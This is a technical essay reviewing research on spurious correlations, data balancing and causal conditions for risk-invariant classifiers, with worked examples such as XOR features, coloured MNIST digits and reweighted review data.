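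The last term is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another and is never negative. When the labels are equally common, the average loss in each cell is therefore at most 0.693. A correlation shift changes only how common the cells are, so the overall average also stays at or below 0.693.

If the classifier can read Z, the full input is uncorrelating because being told Z adds no information, so the loss stays within the limit in both cases where Z is visible. An OR feature alone is not uncorrelating, and a classifier that uses only this feature has a loss of 1.099 in the cell with Y = 0 and Z = 1.

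An XOR feature fails the condition even when it is uncorrelated with the label. It does no harm when the cells are equal and the group attribute is hidden, because the best classifier outputs 1/2 for either value of S. But it can do harm if balancing leaves Z = 1 in only 20% of the examples. The best classifier then outputs 0.8 for S = 1 and 0.2 for S = 0, with a loss of 0.500. Its loss rises to 1.33 in a population where Z = 1 for 80% of the examples, even though label and group attribute are independent in both populations.

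An uncorrelating representation does not guarantee equal losses under every shift, as the visible OR case shows. To guarantee equal losses, Puli and colleagues use a stronger condition, that the representation and label together be independent of the group attribute. In the visible OR case, this condition requires the inputs (S=1, Z=0) and (S=1, Z=1) to have the same representation, because both occur with Y = 1. It requires the same of (S=0, Z=0) and (S=1, Z=1), which both occur with Y = 0. All three possible inputs therefore have the same representation, and the classifier can only output 1/2.

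Puli and colleagues use a similar example to show that the stronger condition can worsen performance. Their feature matches the label 90% of the time in one group and is pure noise in the other. Under every correlation shift, the best uncorrelating representation performs at least as well as any representation that meets the stronger condition, and it performs strictly better on balanced data. A developer who requires equal losses may therefore have to give up accurate predictions for one group without improving them for the other.

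### A Gaussian example

A representation can sometimes remove the group attribute by cancelling it. The Gaussian example of Puli and colleagues, in which Z is aY plus noise, has a second mixed feature besides the one based on Y − Z. The noise in Z has variance 0.5, and the full input is

x₁ = Y − Z + noise with variance 1.5,

x₂ = Y + Z + noise with variance 0.5.

Replacing Z with aY plus noise makes the label's contribution to x₂ equal to (1+a)Y, so the covariance of x₂ with the label is 1 + a, compared with 1 − a for x₁. At a = −2, the covariance is negative for x₂ but positive for x₁, so the paper's example of a = −2 for x₁ was probably meant for x₂.

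On balanced data, where a = 0, the best prediction of the label is (6x₁ + 10x₂)/23. It gives more weight to x₂ because x₂ is less noisy. In terms of the label Y and the group attribute Z, the prediction is (16Y + 4Z)/23 plus noise, so it still depends on Z. Its mean squared error, ((7−4a)² + 112)/529, depends on a.

By contrast, Z cancels in the sum x₁ + x₂, leaving 2Y plus noise. Given the sum, Z provides no further information about the label, so the sum is uncorrelating. The best prediction from the sum is (x₁ + x₂)/3, with a mean squared error of 1/3 for every value of a.

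| a | cov(x₁, Y) | cov(x₂, Y) | Error using x₁ and x₂ separately | Error using only the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 5 | −3 | 1.21 | 0.33 |
| −2 | 3 | −1 | 0.64 | 0.33 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| 2 | −1 | 3 | 0.21 | 0.33 |

Always predicting 0, the average label, gives an error of 1. At a = −4, the classifier trained on balanced data has a larger error than that. Under log loss, which also penalises overconfidence, the classifier is worse than predicting without the input when a is below about −2.13 or above 5.63.

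Using only the sum raises the error on balanced data slightly, from 0.30 to 0.33. It gives a lower error than using both features separately when a is below about −0.26 or above 3.76. Between those values, the shift is mild or makes x₂ more informative, and the classifier that uses both features separately does better. A perfect learner with only balanced data will not choose to use only the sum, because doing so gives a higher loss on that data.

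The difference x₂ − x₁ is also uncorrelating, but only because it equals 2Z plus noise and so carries no information about the label on balanced data. A search for uncorrelating representations must therefore also favor those that are informative about the label. NuRD, the training method of Puli and colleagues, does this.

The sum and the difference are each uncorrelating, but the pair is not. Together they determine x₁ and x₂, so using both is the same as using the full input. The difference helps the classifier estimate the noise in the sum because x₁ is noisier than x₂, and knowing Z would make that estimate more accurate. If x₁ and x₂ were equally noisy, the difference would not help. The best prediction would then weight them equally, and Z would cancel.

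The versions used in experiments have much more unequal noise. Puli and colleagues use noise variances of 9 and 0.01 with a binary label. The best classifier on balanced data then gives x₂ about 5.5 times the weight of x₁. McConnell (2025), in *Meta Learning not to Learn*, uses the same variances and expects them to make the less noisy mixture an easy shortcut. Like Puli and colleagues' method, his supplements reweighting with a step that limits the information the representation carries about the group attribute.

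### When the rule itself changes

These guarantees assume that P(x|y,z), the distribution of inputs given the label and group attribute, stays fixed. If the rule that produces an exact XOR feature from the label and group attribute changes, even a classifier that reads both the feature and the group attribute can lose its perfect accuracy.

If S becomes random, the classifier's accuracy falls to 50%. If the rule reverses, so that S is 1 when label and group attribute agree, the classifier is wrong on every example. The same problem arises even if S breaks the XOR rule in a random 5% of the training examples. The best classifier then has a loss of 0.199 in every cell, but its loss rises to 1.52 if S becomes random and 2.85 if the rule reverses.

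With the generated bird pictures, the rule would change as soon as the developer used the classifier on real photographs. These lack the traces that marked the unusual backgrounds in training, so S is always 0 and a classifier that relies on S and Z predicts the bird from the background alone. If 95% of the new birds are on their usual background, its accuracy is 95%, which could look like success, but it misclassifies every waterbird on land. Its accuracy is 50% if half the birds are on their usual background, and 10% if only a tenth are.

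Balanced data may not reveal this. Suppose the bird's shape also determines the label exactly. A classifier that uses the shape and one that combines S with Z then agree on every training example and under every correlation shift. They disagree only on inputs that the old rule never produces, such as a waterbird on land without the trace. Even unlimited training data would therefore give a perfect learner no basis for preferring the shape.

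Whether a feature counts as spurious therefore depends on which changes one expects. Puli and colleagues define spurious correlations as relationships that are prone to change between training and test data. The combination of S and Z is as reliable as the bird's shape if only the association between label and group attribute can change, but not if the rule can change too. Schrouff and colleagues treat deciding which shifts are possible as a matter of domain knowledge, and they expect shifts other than correlation shifts to need other conditions.

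Guarding against a rule change can substantially increase a classifier's loss. If the core feature is right only 90% of the time, a classifier that uses only that feature has a loss of 0.325 under every correlation shift, whereas one that also uses an exact XOR feature and the group attribute has a loss of zero. The developer has to decide whether a rule change is likely enough to justify the higher loss, and can't estimate that likelihood from the balanced data.

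## Causal conditions under which balancing works

A developer has to know how the data came about to judge which changes are likely. Researchers often record this knowledge in a causal graph, where an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly influences the second. Two variables can be correlated without an arrow between them because they may share a common cause, called a confounder, as when a cold climate brings both polar bears and snow. The correlation can also come from selection, if whoever compiled the data kept or dropped examples according to both variables. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) describes a hypothetical collection limited to films with at least 100 reviews. If only excellent horror films get that many reviews but most romantic comedies do, genre and rating are correlated in the collection.

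A collider is a variable with arrows coming in from two others. Its two causes can be unrelated overall but related among examples where the collider has the same value. For example, pneumonia and intensive care are related among patients whose images look like portable X-rays.

### Whether the label causes the input

In most image tasks the label causes the input. For example, the kind of animal in a photo determines the pixels. Researchers call such a task anti-causal because the classifier predicts the cause from the effect. In a causal task the input causes the label. For example, readers vote on whether a product review is helpful after reading it, so the text influences the votes.

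Whether a task is causal or anti-causal depends on the label, not the kind of data. Veitch and colleagues used Amazon clothing reviews for both. Predicting helpfulness votes from the text was the causal task. Predicting whether the product had the category tag "Clothing" was anti-causal, because the kind of product influences what reviewers write.

### The three parts of the input

The division of the input into a core part C, a group-only part B and a mixed part S comes from the same paper. Veitch and colleagues define the parts only by their causal relation to the label Y and the group attribute Z, so nobody has to list every topic or tone that a text might have. In an anti-causal task, the label influences C, the group attribute influences B, and both influence S. In the bear photographs, C, B and S could be the body shape, the snow and the fur colour, respectively.

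The paper's example of a mixed part is the name Adam Sandler in film reviews, where the label is the star rating and the group attribute is the genre. If Sandler appears in good comedies and in bad films of other genres, his name marks the reviews where "good" and "comedy" are both true or both false, which is the opposite of an XOR feature. In a causal task, the mixed part lies on a path from the group attribute to the label. For example, a very enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer and more detailed review, which readers find more helpful.

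The parts are functions of the input and need not be separate regions of it. In the Gaussian example of Puli and colleagues, the core part was a sum in which Z cancelled. *Invariant Feature Extraction Through Conditional Independence and the Optimal Transport Barycenter Problem* (2025) has a similar example in which one of the two features is just Z plus noise, so even a group-only feature can help build the core part.

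### A sufficient condition

Makar, Packer and colleagues (2022) proved an early version of the result in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*. Their proof covers one graph, in which the label influences the input only through a core part that the classifier can recover completely from the input. They also assume overlap, meaning that every label that occurs appears with every group attribute value that occurs. Under these assumptions, the best classifier on balanced data uses only the core part and has the same loss under every correlation shift.

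Schrouff and colleagues separate out what this argument needs. Their Proposition 4.2 has two conditions, both on the balanced distribution Q:

1. C is independent of Z given Y. Bears on snow and bears on grass have the same range of body shapes.
2. C is a sufficient statistic for Y, meaning that E_Q[Y | X] = E_Q[Y | C]. Once the classifier has the core part, the rest of the input does not improve its prediction.

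If both hold, the classifier f(X) = E_Q[Y | X] is risk-invariant. For the proof, take any distribution P′ that a correlation shift can produce. Then

P′(c|y) = Σ_z P′(c|y,z) P′(z|y) = Σ_z Q(c|y,z) P′(z|y) = Q(c|y).

The second step holds because a correlation shift leaves each cell's contents unchanged, and the third holds because of condition 1. The shift also leaves P(y) unchanged, so the joint distribution of C and Y stays the same. The classifier's output depends only on C, by condition 2, so its loss stays the same.

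Schrouff and colleagues add that this classifier is optimal for the whole family of distributions. That is true only in Makar and colleagues' sense that no other risk-invariant classifier has a lower loss. Where nearly all bears stand on snow, a classifier that also uses the snow can do better. But no classifier has a lower worst-case loss over the family, because the family includes the balanced distribution, where f has the lowest possible loss.

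Corollary 4.3 restates the conditions for the original data. Let R stand for the group-only and mixed parts together. Balancing works if, in the original distribution P,

R ⊥ (Y, C) | Z and C ⊥ Z | Y,

where ⊥ means "is independent of" and the bar means "given". The task is to show that these make C a sufficient statistic after balancing. By Bayes' rule, Q(y | r, c) is proportional to

P(y) Σ_z P(r | c, y, z) P(c | y, z) P(z).

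The first condition reduces P(r | c, y, z) to P(r | z). The second reduces P(c | y, z) to P(c | y), which can move outside the sum. The remaining sum, Σ_z P(r | z) P(z), is the same for both labels, so it cancels. The result is P(y | c), which does not depend on R.

A mixed part breaks the replacement of P(r | c, y, z) by P(r | z), because S still depends on the label when the group attribute is fixed. The sum then equals Q(r|y), and the odds that Y = 1 are

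P(1)/P(0) × P(c|1)/P(c|0) × Q(r|1)/Q(r|0).

For an OR feature with equal cells and a hidden group attribute, the last ratio is 2 when S = 1, which doubles the odds of Y = 1. This is why the classifier with a 90% core feature outputs 0.18 instead of 0.10 when the core feature indicates Y = 0.

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, as XOR features show. With equal cells and a hidden group attribute, an XOR feature makes the last ratio 1 and drops out, although it violates the first condition of Corollary 4.3. If the group attribute is visible, a classifier that combines it with the XOR feature is risk-invariant without using the core part, so the conditions of Proposition 4.2 are not necessary either. That classifier would still be unsuitable for a developer who wanted it to use the animal.

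On balanced data, the condition C ⊥ Z | Y makes the group attribute Z independent of the label Y and the core part C jointly. A classifier that uses only C therefore satisfies the fairness criteria of demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity on that data. Predictive parity requires that Z give no further information about Y once the classifier's output is known.

### Four graphs

Schrouff and colleagues apply the conditions to four graphs, each with a confounder linking the label and the group attribute. The table's middle columns show whether each condition of Corollary 4.3 holds, and the last two give the paper's conclusions about joint balancing.

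| Graph | R ⊥ (Y, C) given Z | C ⊥ Z given Y | Risk-invariant | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label causes input, no mixed part | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Input causes label, no mixed part | yes | no | yes | no |
| Label causes input, second confounding attribute | no | yes | no | no |
| Label causes input, mixed part | no | yes | no | no |

The first graph describes the MNIST task with coloured noise, where balancing worked. In the third, another attribute V also correlates with the label and leaves its own trace in the image, such as a watermark. After balancing label and background, the watermark still depends on the label once the background is fixed, so the derivation fails at the same line as for a mixed feature. If the developer knows about V and every combination of label, background and V has examples, balancing on V as well can remove this correlation. Balancing cannot remove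 the dependence of fur colour on species, because it is part of how the photographs arise.

In the second graph, the shortcut depends only on the group attribute, but balancing still has a drawback. Schrouff and colleagues tested this case on Amazon clothing reviews. They drew a random variable U for each review, flipped some helpfulness labels according to U, and made a synthetic group attribute that usually followed U. The group attribute determined whether common words such as "the" and "my" received the suffix "xxxx" or "yyyy". They then trained BERT, a language model, to predict helpfulness.

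| Training data | Accuracy on own training distribution | Accuracy, label and group unrelated | Worst-group accuracy | Equalized-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-balanced | 0.658 | 0.558 | 0.092 | 0.542 |
| Jointly balanced | 0.574 | 0.583 | 0.399 | 0.060 |

Joint balancing raised worst-group accuracy from 0.092 to 0.399, still below the 0.5 expected from random guessing. Accuracy on the training distribution fell from 0.658 to 0.574, which Schrouff and colleagues describe as a large loss. The comparison overstates the loss because each model was scored on its own training distribution, and the suffix helps on only one of them. On the common test set, the jointly balanced model did slightly better. Their second experiment, which added a penalty that pushes the output towards independence from the group attribute, provides stronger evidence. At similar penalty strengths, models trained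 on the original data were more accurate than models trained on balanced data across a range of test populations.

### Balancing is not the same as deleting an arrow

In the first and fourth graphs, joint balancing removes the link between label and group attribute and leaves everything else unchanged. The balanced distribution for the first graph is P(y) P(z) P(c|y) P(b|z), which is exactly what the graph without the confounder implies. For the fourth graph, it is P(y) P(z) P(c|y) P(s|y,z) if S is the only part besides C. Mixed features remain a problem in the fourth graph because balancing does not remove the arrows from label and group attribute into S.

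Proposition 5.1 of Schrouff and colleagues states that balancing is not right in general. The second graph shows why: the label is a collider, caused by both the core part and the confounder. Balancing weights each example according to its label, which can create a correlation between the core part and the group attribute that was absent from the original data.

Suppose a site has 1,000 reviews. Half are about books and half about other products, and half of each kind are detailed. All book reviews are positive and all others are negative. Readers find 90% of the detailed book reviews helpful and 50% of the brief ones. The figures for other products are 50% and 10%. Helpfulness is the label, sentiment is the group attribute, and detail is the core part. Sentiment does not influence whether readers find a review helpful, but 70% of the positive reviews are helpful and only 30% of the negative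 ones are.

Joint balancing gives a weight of 1.67 to positive unhelpful reviews, which are mostly brief, and to negative helpful reviews, which are mostly detailed. The other two cells get 0.71. After balancing, 40% of the positive reviews and 60% of the negative ones are detailed, compared with half of each before. Balancing therefore does more than delete the link, since that alone would have left detail and sentiment unrelated. The core part is also no longer a sufficient statistic, because the best classifier outputs 0.79 for a detailed positive review and 0.70 for a detailed negative one.

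Schrouff and colleagues ran a similar simulation. After balancing, chi-squared tests showed no significant dependence between label and group attribute (p = 0.34), but a significant one between the core part and the group attribute (p < 0.0001). Their anti-causal example in support of the proposition is less convincing. It shows that the input depends on the group attribute after balancing, but the graph with the link deleted allows that dependence because it has a path between the two.

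The invented reviews also give reason to doubt the "yes" for risk-invariance in the second row of the table of graphs. A classifier that calls a review helpful if it is detailed is 70% accurate on the original data. Under correlation shifts, its accuracy ranges from 64%, when all helpful reviews are positive and all unhelpful ones negative, to 83% in the opposite case. Its accuracy stays constant if only the link between product and sentiment changes, for instance if book reviewers become more critical, because that does not affect how detail relates to helpfulness. The experiment cannot resolve this doubt, because the two accuracies that Schrouff and colleagues compare, 0.574 and 0.583, both come from data in which label and group attribute are unrelated.

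Deleting the link from product to sentiment exactly requires different weights. *Score-Based Methods for Selecting Direct Causes in Reweighted Distributions* (2026) gives the standard form from causal inference, p\*(A)/p(A|C), where A is the treatment, C is the observed confounders and p\* is a distribution that the researcher chooses. For the reviews, the weight would be P(z)/P(z|u), where z is the sentiment and u is the kind of product. This weight cancels the product's influence on sentiment and leaves the relation between product, detail and helpfulness unchanged. But the developer must observe the confounder and have data for every combination of confounder and group attribute. This site doesn't meet the second requirement because it has no negative book reviews.

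Whether balancing works depends on the source of the correlation as well as the causal direction of the task. Suppose sentiment and helpfulness were originally unrelated, but a moderator deleted most of the negative unhelpful reviews, considering only those two attributes. Within each combination of sentiment and helpfulness, the surviving reviews are then a random sample of the original ones. Both conditions of Corollary 4.3 hold, so balancing works even though the input causes the label. This example is consistent with Schrouff and colleagues' statement that most causal tasks fail the conditions.

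### Features that the label needs

Some features that look like shortcuts are needed to predict the label. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, discuss negation words in MultiNLI, a benchmark of sentence pairs that may contradict each other. "The differential will not grow" contradicts the statement that the differential compounds to a hefty sum over time, but without the word "not" it no longer does. A classifier therefore needs to take negation words into account without answering "contradiction" whenever it finds one.

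The distinction is based on two counterfactual probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that the label would change if the feature did, among examples that have both the feature and the label. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature would produce the label, among examples that have neither. A director's name in a film review has low values for both. The word "not" has high necessity and low sufficiency, as do most features that language researchers call spurious.

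Joshi and colleagues tested balancing on an irrelevant feature, two exclamation marks at the end of a sentence, and a needed one, the share of words that the two sentences have in common. They made the labels equally frequent within each group, trained a model on one group and tested it on the other. With exclamation marks, performance was similar across groups. With word overlap, models trained on high-overlap pairs did poorly on low-overlap pairs, even though overlap was not correlated with the label in training. They attribute this to the groups requiring different knowledge. High-overlap pairs may require knowing whether two words are synonyms, and low-overlap pairs may require facts, such as that northern Canada is cold. Training on one group alone is a harsher test than training on balanced data from both, so the result is better evidence that the groups differ than of what balancing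 achieves.

Removing a needed feature is worse than leaving it in. When Joshi and colleagues repeatedly removed information about word overlap from a model's internal features, accuracy on the minority group fell sharply, whereas removing information about exclamation marks had little effect.

They also built a task in which the label is an XOR. Each input is a sequence of ten symbols, and the label Y is 1 if either the first two symbols match or the symbol 2 is present, but not both. If S is the match and the group attribute Z is the presence of the symbol 2, then Y = S XOR Z. This is equivalent to S = Y XOR Z, which gives the same table as a mixed XOR feature. The classifier needs both features in this task, whereas with generated bird pictures the developer wants it to ignore both the image traces and the background. The frequencies of the three variables can be identical in the two cases,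 so the developer can't determine which case applies from any statistic calculated from them.

In the same kind of task, Veitch and colleagues treated negation as a group attribute and trained a model to satisfy equalized odds with respect to it. This improved worst-group accuracy considerably and lowered overall accuracy only a little. The results are compatible because equalized odds does not require a classifier to ignore "not", and a classifier that is always right satisfies it. Annotators tended to negate a statement when asked to write a contradiction, and a model can rely less on that habit while still using the word.

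The stricter requirement in the same paper, counterfactual invariance, does force a classifier to discard useful features. The classifier's output must be the same as it would have been if the group attribute, and everything it affects, had been different, so the classifier cannot use the mixed part at all. Veitch and colleagues prove that such a classifier does not always have the lowest worst-case loss, because the mixed part can be informative in every population.

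### Using the conditions in practice

All of these results assume unlimited data. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, show that with little data, removing a spurious feature can increase error even when the core features determine the label exactly. In their simplest example, the target is 2z₁ + 2z₂, the spurious feature is z₁ + αz₂, and the only training example has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0. A model without the spurious feature predicts 2z₁. If the feature is included, the solution with the smallest weights predicts 2z₁ + αz₂, which is closer to the target for any α between 0 and 4. They also prove that making the target and the spurious feature independent does not guarantee that removing the feature helps.

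Recent work has mostly questioned whether developers can apply causal conditions. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) cite the conditions of Schrouff and colleagues but consider a causal framework difficult to use in practice. They suggest measuring how far apart the groups lie in a pretrained model's internal features. They tested this by fine-tuning models on four image and text datasets, varying one group's share of the data from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. A chest X-ray model did equally well on older patients whether or not it had trained on any. A skin-lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if its training data included no images from that source. Separation in the internal features correlated with such differences, while neither a group's share of the original training data nor the model's initial performance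 on the group predicted them consistently.

Alloula and colleagues also prove that if the two groups have nearly the same internal features within each label, changing each group's share of the training data while retraining only the last layer cannot change either group's accuracy much. This premise is an approximate form of C ⊥ Z | Y for everything the model has encoded. It can be used to identify cases where balancing is unnecessary, but not to predict whether balancing will succeed when the groups' features are far apart, since plain background and a mixed feature can both separate the groups. Their experiments also changed only the size of each group, which is not the same as breaking the correlation between group and label.

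A developer who draws a graph may still reach the wrong conclusion. *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices* (2026) reports two equivalent causal graphs that led to different fairness outcomes. Data alone cannot distinguish between graphs that imply the same independences, so the developer has to choose between them using knowledge of the subject.

The family of shifts may also be too narrow. Correlation shifts keep the frequency of each label fixed, but *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) points out that in anti-causal text tasks this frequency can vary between populations while P(x|y) stays the same, so the correct output must vary too. If a core feature is right 90% of the time and points to Y = 1, the output should be 0.9 when the labels are equally common but 0.5 when one example in ten has Y = 1. An invariant predictor is also not always the best choice. In a regression example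 in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (2026), the best set of features depends on the size of the shift, and the ordinary predictor is best when there is no shift.

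## What trained networks do with mixed features

A real network learns from a limited sample, in small steps from a random starting point, and can settle on a worse solution than a perfect learner would. Schrouff and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on balanced data with an OR feature, and it misclassified almost every test image in one of the four cells. But their test set also changed the rule that produced the feature, which weakens the result as evidence against balancing.

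### An OR feature in coloured digits

The experiment reuses the MNIST task with red or blue noise at the top of each image. In the first experiment the colour followed Z. Here it follows Y OR Z, so the noise is red when both are 0 and blue otherwise. A red image therefore always has Y = 0. The four combinations of Y and Z are about equally common in training, so about two thirds of the blue images have Y = 1.

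For the test, Schrouff and colleagues went back to the test images of the first experiment, as their appendix explains. Label and group attribute are unrelated in those images too, but the colour follows Z alone. Only one cell looks different as a result:

| Cell | Colour in training | Colour in test | Accuracy, training colours | Accuracy, test colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y = 0, Z = 0 | red | red | 1.00 | 1.00 |
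| Y = 0, Z = 1 | blue | blue | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Y = 1, Z = 0 | blue | red | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| Y = 1, Z = 1 | blue | blue | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The last two columns are a reconstruction. The paper reports only an accuracy of 0.903 on the training distribution, 0.672 on the test images and 0.000 in the worst group. Suppose the network answers Y = 0 for every red image, and on blue images is right for a share a of those with Y = 0 and a share b of those with Y = 1. Then

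(1 + a + 2b)/4 = 0.903 and (1 + 0 + a + b)/4 = 0.672,

which gives a = 0.764 and b = 0.924.

Two free numbers will fit almost any two results, so this match proves little by itself. The other reported figures are a better check. The worst cell comes out at zero, as it should. The equalized-odds gap should be about ½(0.924 + 0.236) = 0.58, and the paper reports 0.554 with a standard deviation of 0.028. (The paper's formula for worst-group accuracy again compares only the two values of Z. It would give about 0.5 here, because half of the red test images have Y = 0.)

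So the experiment tests what happens when the colour rule changes. If the colours had still followed the OR rule, a test set in which label and group attribute were unrelated would have had the same distribution as the training data, and accuracy would have stayed near 0.903. The equivalent change in the hospital example would be that the other wards stop using the portable machine for patients with pneumonia. A classifier that had learned "no portable X-ray, no pneumonia" would then miss every case of pneumonia outside intensive care.

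The reconstructed accuracies also give an estimate for the shift that balancing is supposed to handle. With equally common labels and r again standing for P(Z=1 | Y=0), the network's accuracy under a correlation shift would be

½(1 − r + 0.764r) + ½ × 0.924 = 0.962 − 0.118r,

which lies between 0.844 and 0.962. The worst cell would have an accuracy of 0.764, and the equalized-odds gap would be about 0.12. The network is therefore neither risk-invariant nor fair even while the OR rule holds, as Schrouff and colleagues conclude, but most of the collapse they measured comes from the change of rule.

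A better network would widen this difference. Labels match the true digit 98% of the time, so a classifier that read every digit correctly would have an accuracy of 0.98 on blue images, and between 0.98 and 0.99 overall under every correlation shift. On the recoloured test images, its accuracy would still be only 0.74, with zero in the worst cell. The training data contain no red image with Y = 1, so the classifier is not penalised for treating red as proof of Y = 0.

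Schrouff and colleagues again used a linear classifier to recover Z from the network. In the test images, this is the same as recovering the colour. The classifier's accuracy averaged 0.881 with a standard deviation of 0.223, so it must have done much worse in some runs. The network's worst-group accuracy stayed near zero (0.000 ± 0.001), so the colour determined its answer in those runs too. A low score from such a classifier is therefore poor evidence that a network ignores a feature. Adding a penalty to the training loss raised worst-group accuracy markedly on the same data.

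### A second shortcut that balancing leaves in place

In a companion experiment, the colour follows Z as in the original task, and each image also has a green cross at the top left or top right. The cross is on one particular side in 90% of the images with Y = 1 and 20% of those with Y = 0. Schrouff and colleagues balanced label and colour but not the position of the cross. The network's accuracy was 0.769 on its training distribution and 0.647 on a test set where neither colour nor cross position was related to the label. Worst-group accuracy was 0.555, and the equalized-odds gap was 0.094.

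These figures look much milder than those for the OR feature, partly because each group is a combination of label and colour, so its accuracy averages over images where the cross indicates the right label and images where it indicates the wrong one. When the labels are equally common, the cross indicates the right label in 85% of the original images. If balancing left that share unchanged, the two reported accuracies imply that the network was right on about 82% of those images and about 47% of the rest.

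Under the same assumption, a rule based only on the cross would score 0.85 on the training distribution, well above the network's 0.769. The balanced network in the original colour experiment reached 0.871 from the digits without any cross. This network therefore did worse than either cue alone would allow, and the paper does not explain why. The experiment shows that a network can learn a shortcut that the developer did not balance, but it is less informative about how much a well-trained network would rely on one.

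### What a new last layer can and cannot remove

In a simple case, we can calculate exactly what last-layer retraining does to a mixed feature. Suppose the network encodes S and Z as separate internal features, and the four cells are equal in size. The new layer outputs a + bS + cZ, with the weights chosen by least squares to minimise the average squared difference between the output and the label.

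Under OR, only three combinations of S and Z occur. When both are 0, the label is always 0. When S = 1 and Z = 0, it is always 1. When both are 1, it is 1 half of the time. Three weights can match these three averages exactly, which requires

a = 0, b = 1 and c = −1/2.

The group attribute Z gets a negative weight, although it is independent of the label, because it corrects for the cases in which Z alone is enough to make S equal 1. The outputs (0, 1 and 1/2) match those of a perfect learner that sees both S and Z. Retraining on balanced data therefore leaves the classifier dependent on the shortcut and makes it depend on the group attribute as well. Logistic regression, the usual choice in practice, gives the same pattern, with weights on S and Z in the ratio 2 to −1.

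A core feature reduces these weights. If it matches the label with probability p in every cell, and k = 2p − 1, then the weight on S is

b = (1 − k²) / (1 − k²/2),

and the weight on Z is still −b/2. For p = 0.9, S has a weight of 0.53 and the core feature 0.59. For p = 0.98, they are 0.15 and 0.89. The weight on S reaches zero only if the core feature is always right.

Under XOR with equal cells, S and Z are each uncorrelated with the label and with each other, so least squares gives both a weight of zero. If there is a core feature, the retrained last layer uses only that. Last-layer retraining can therefore remove an XOR shortcut that a whole network trained on the same balanced data could learn by combining S and Z.

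This protection depends on equal cells. If balancing leaves Z = 1 in only 20% of the examples, S gets a weight of 0.6. It also depends on what the earlier layers have computed. If an internal feature is already the XOR of S and Z, it equals the label in every example, so training a new last layer will tend to give it weight. A developer who relies on last-layer retraining therefore needs to know whether ordinary training produces such features.

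### Whether networks learn XOR features

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) also studies how networks learn an XOR, but in its data the XOR is the core feature and the shortcut is simpler. Each example is a list of d values, each 1 or −1. The label is −x₁x₂, which is 1 exactly when the first two values differ. The third value is the shortcut, which agrees with the label in a fraction 1 − λ of the examples. The remaining values are noise. The network has one hidden layer and learns by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps, each based on a fresh batch of examples.

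Earlier work proved that, without the shortcut, such a network can learn the XOR from a number of examples roughly proportional to d. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that this amount of data is no longer enough if the shortcut is nearly perfect, meaning that λ shrinks faster than 1/log d as d grows. The network then classifies almost every example by the shortcut, so its accuracy approaches 1 where the shortcut agrees with the label and 0 where it disagrees.

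The proof follows the two features through training. At first both grow roughly in proportion to their current size, but each step also adds a fixed amount to the shortcut's weight that is larger by a factor of about √d, so the shortcut grows faster. Once the network classifies the majority of examples confidently, their loss is too small to contribute much to further learning, and the XOR almost stops growing.

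Weaker correlations give the XOR a chance. In simulations with d = 100, several neurons began to encode it at around step 500, while other neurons kept the shortcut. In a simplified model of a single neuron, the XOR grows at the rate

2λ(1−λ) ln((1−λ)/λ).

This rate is 0.40 when the shortcut fails in 10% of the examples and 0.09 when it fails in 1%, so learning is about four times slower in the second case. The formula does not apply to balanced data (λ = 1/2), where it gives a rate of zero only because the simplified model ties the neuron's output weight to the size of the shortcut. Balancing this dataset restores the problem without a shortcut, which the network can learn.

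In Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), *Complexity Matters*, the shortcut can also be an XOR. A parity extends XOR to more inputs by multiplying several values of 1 or −1. In one experiment, the label was a parity of ten inputs (the core feature). The shortcut was a parity of four other inputs, and it matched the label 90% of the time. The network learned the shortcut first and the core feature later. In the paper's experiments with unlimited fresh data, networks eventually fitted the core feature even when the shortcut matched the label 99% of the time.

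Qiu and colleagues calculate that once part of the network makes the best possible use of a shortcut with agreement λ, the gradient that drives the learning of the core feature shrinks to 4λ(1−λ) of its original size. That is 36% for an agreement of 90%, and 4% for 99%. (LaBonte and Muthukumar use λ for disagreement instead.) The smaller gradient slows the learning of the core feature, and with limited data, slower learning also meant worse final performance.

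These experiments show that a network can rely on a parity if the core feature is harder to learn. But this shortcut is a parity of its own input values, not of the label and a group attribute. Its value serves as the group attribute, so it carries no information about the label in a dataset where the two agree half of the time. Qiu and colleagues note that they keep core and shortcut features completely separate, which may not be the case in real data. Neither paper trains a network on an XOR of label and group attribute.

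Both papers suggest what to look for in a case like the generated bird pictures, where the background and the traces of the image generator together determine the label. If the bird's shape is easy to recognise, the network will probably learn it first and have little loss left to reduce by combining the background and the traces. If the two kinds of bird are hard to tell apart, the network may learn the combination first. This is an extrapolation, because the networks in these papers receive the relevant values as inputs, whereas an image classifier must first extract the background and the traces from the pixels.

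### Networks that fit every example

Balancing can also fail when there is no mixed feature at all. One reason is the weakness of reweighting in networks that fit every training example, which a short calculation makes precise. The margin m of an example measures how strongly the network favours the correct label, and it is negative if the network is wrong. For large margins the log loss is close to e^(−m), and giving the example a weight w turns this into

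w e^(−m) = e^(−(m − ln w)).

A weight of 4 therefore has the same effect as lowering the margin by 1.39. This matters while margins are around 1 or 2. But a network that classifies every training example correctly can keep reducing its loss by increasing all the margins, and 1.39 is negligible next to a very large margin. This would explain why reweighting needed early stopping in Idrissi and colleagues' toy problem.

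If a linear classifier can separate the classes, ordinary training moves it towards the max-margin solution, which has the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1. Reweighting the examples does not change this solution, because its definition does not depend on how much each example counts in the loss. Subsampling can change it, because discarding an example removes that example's margin requirement.

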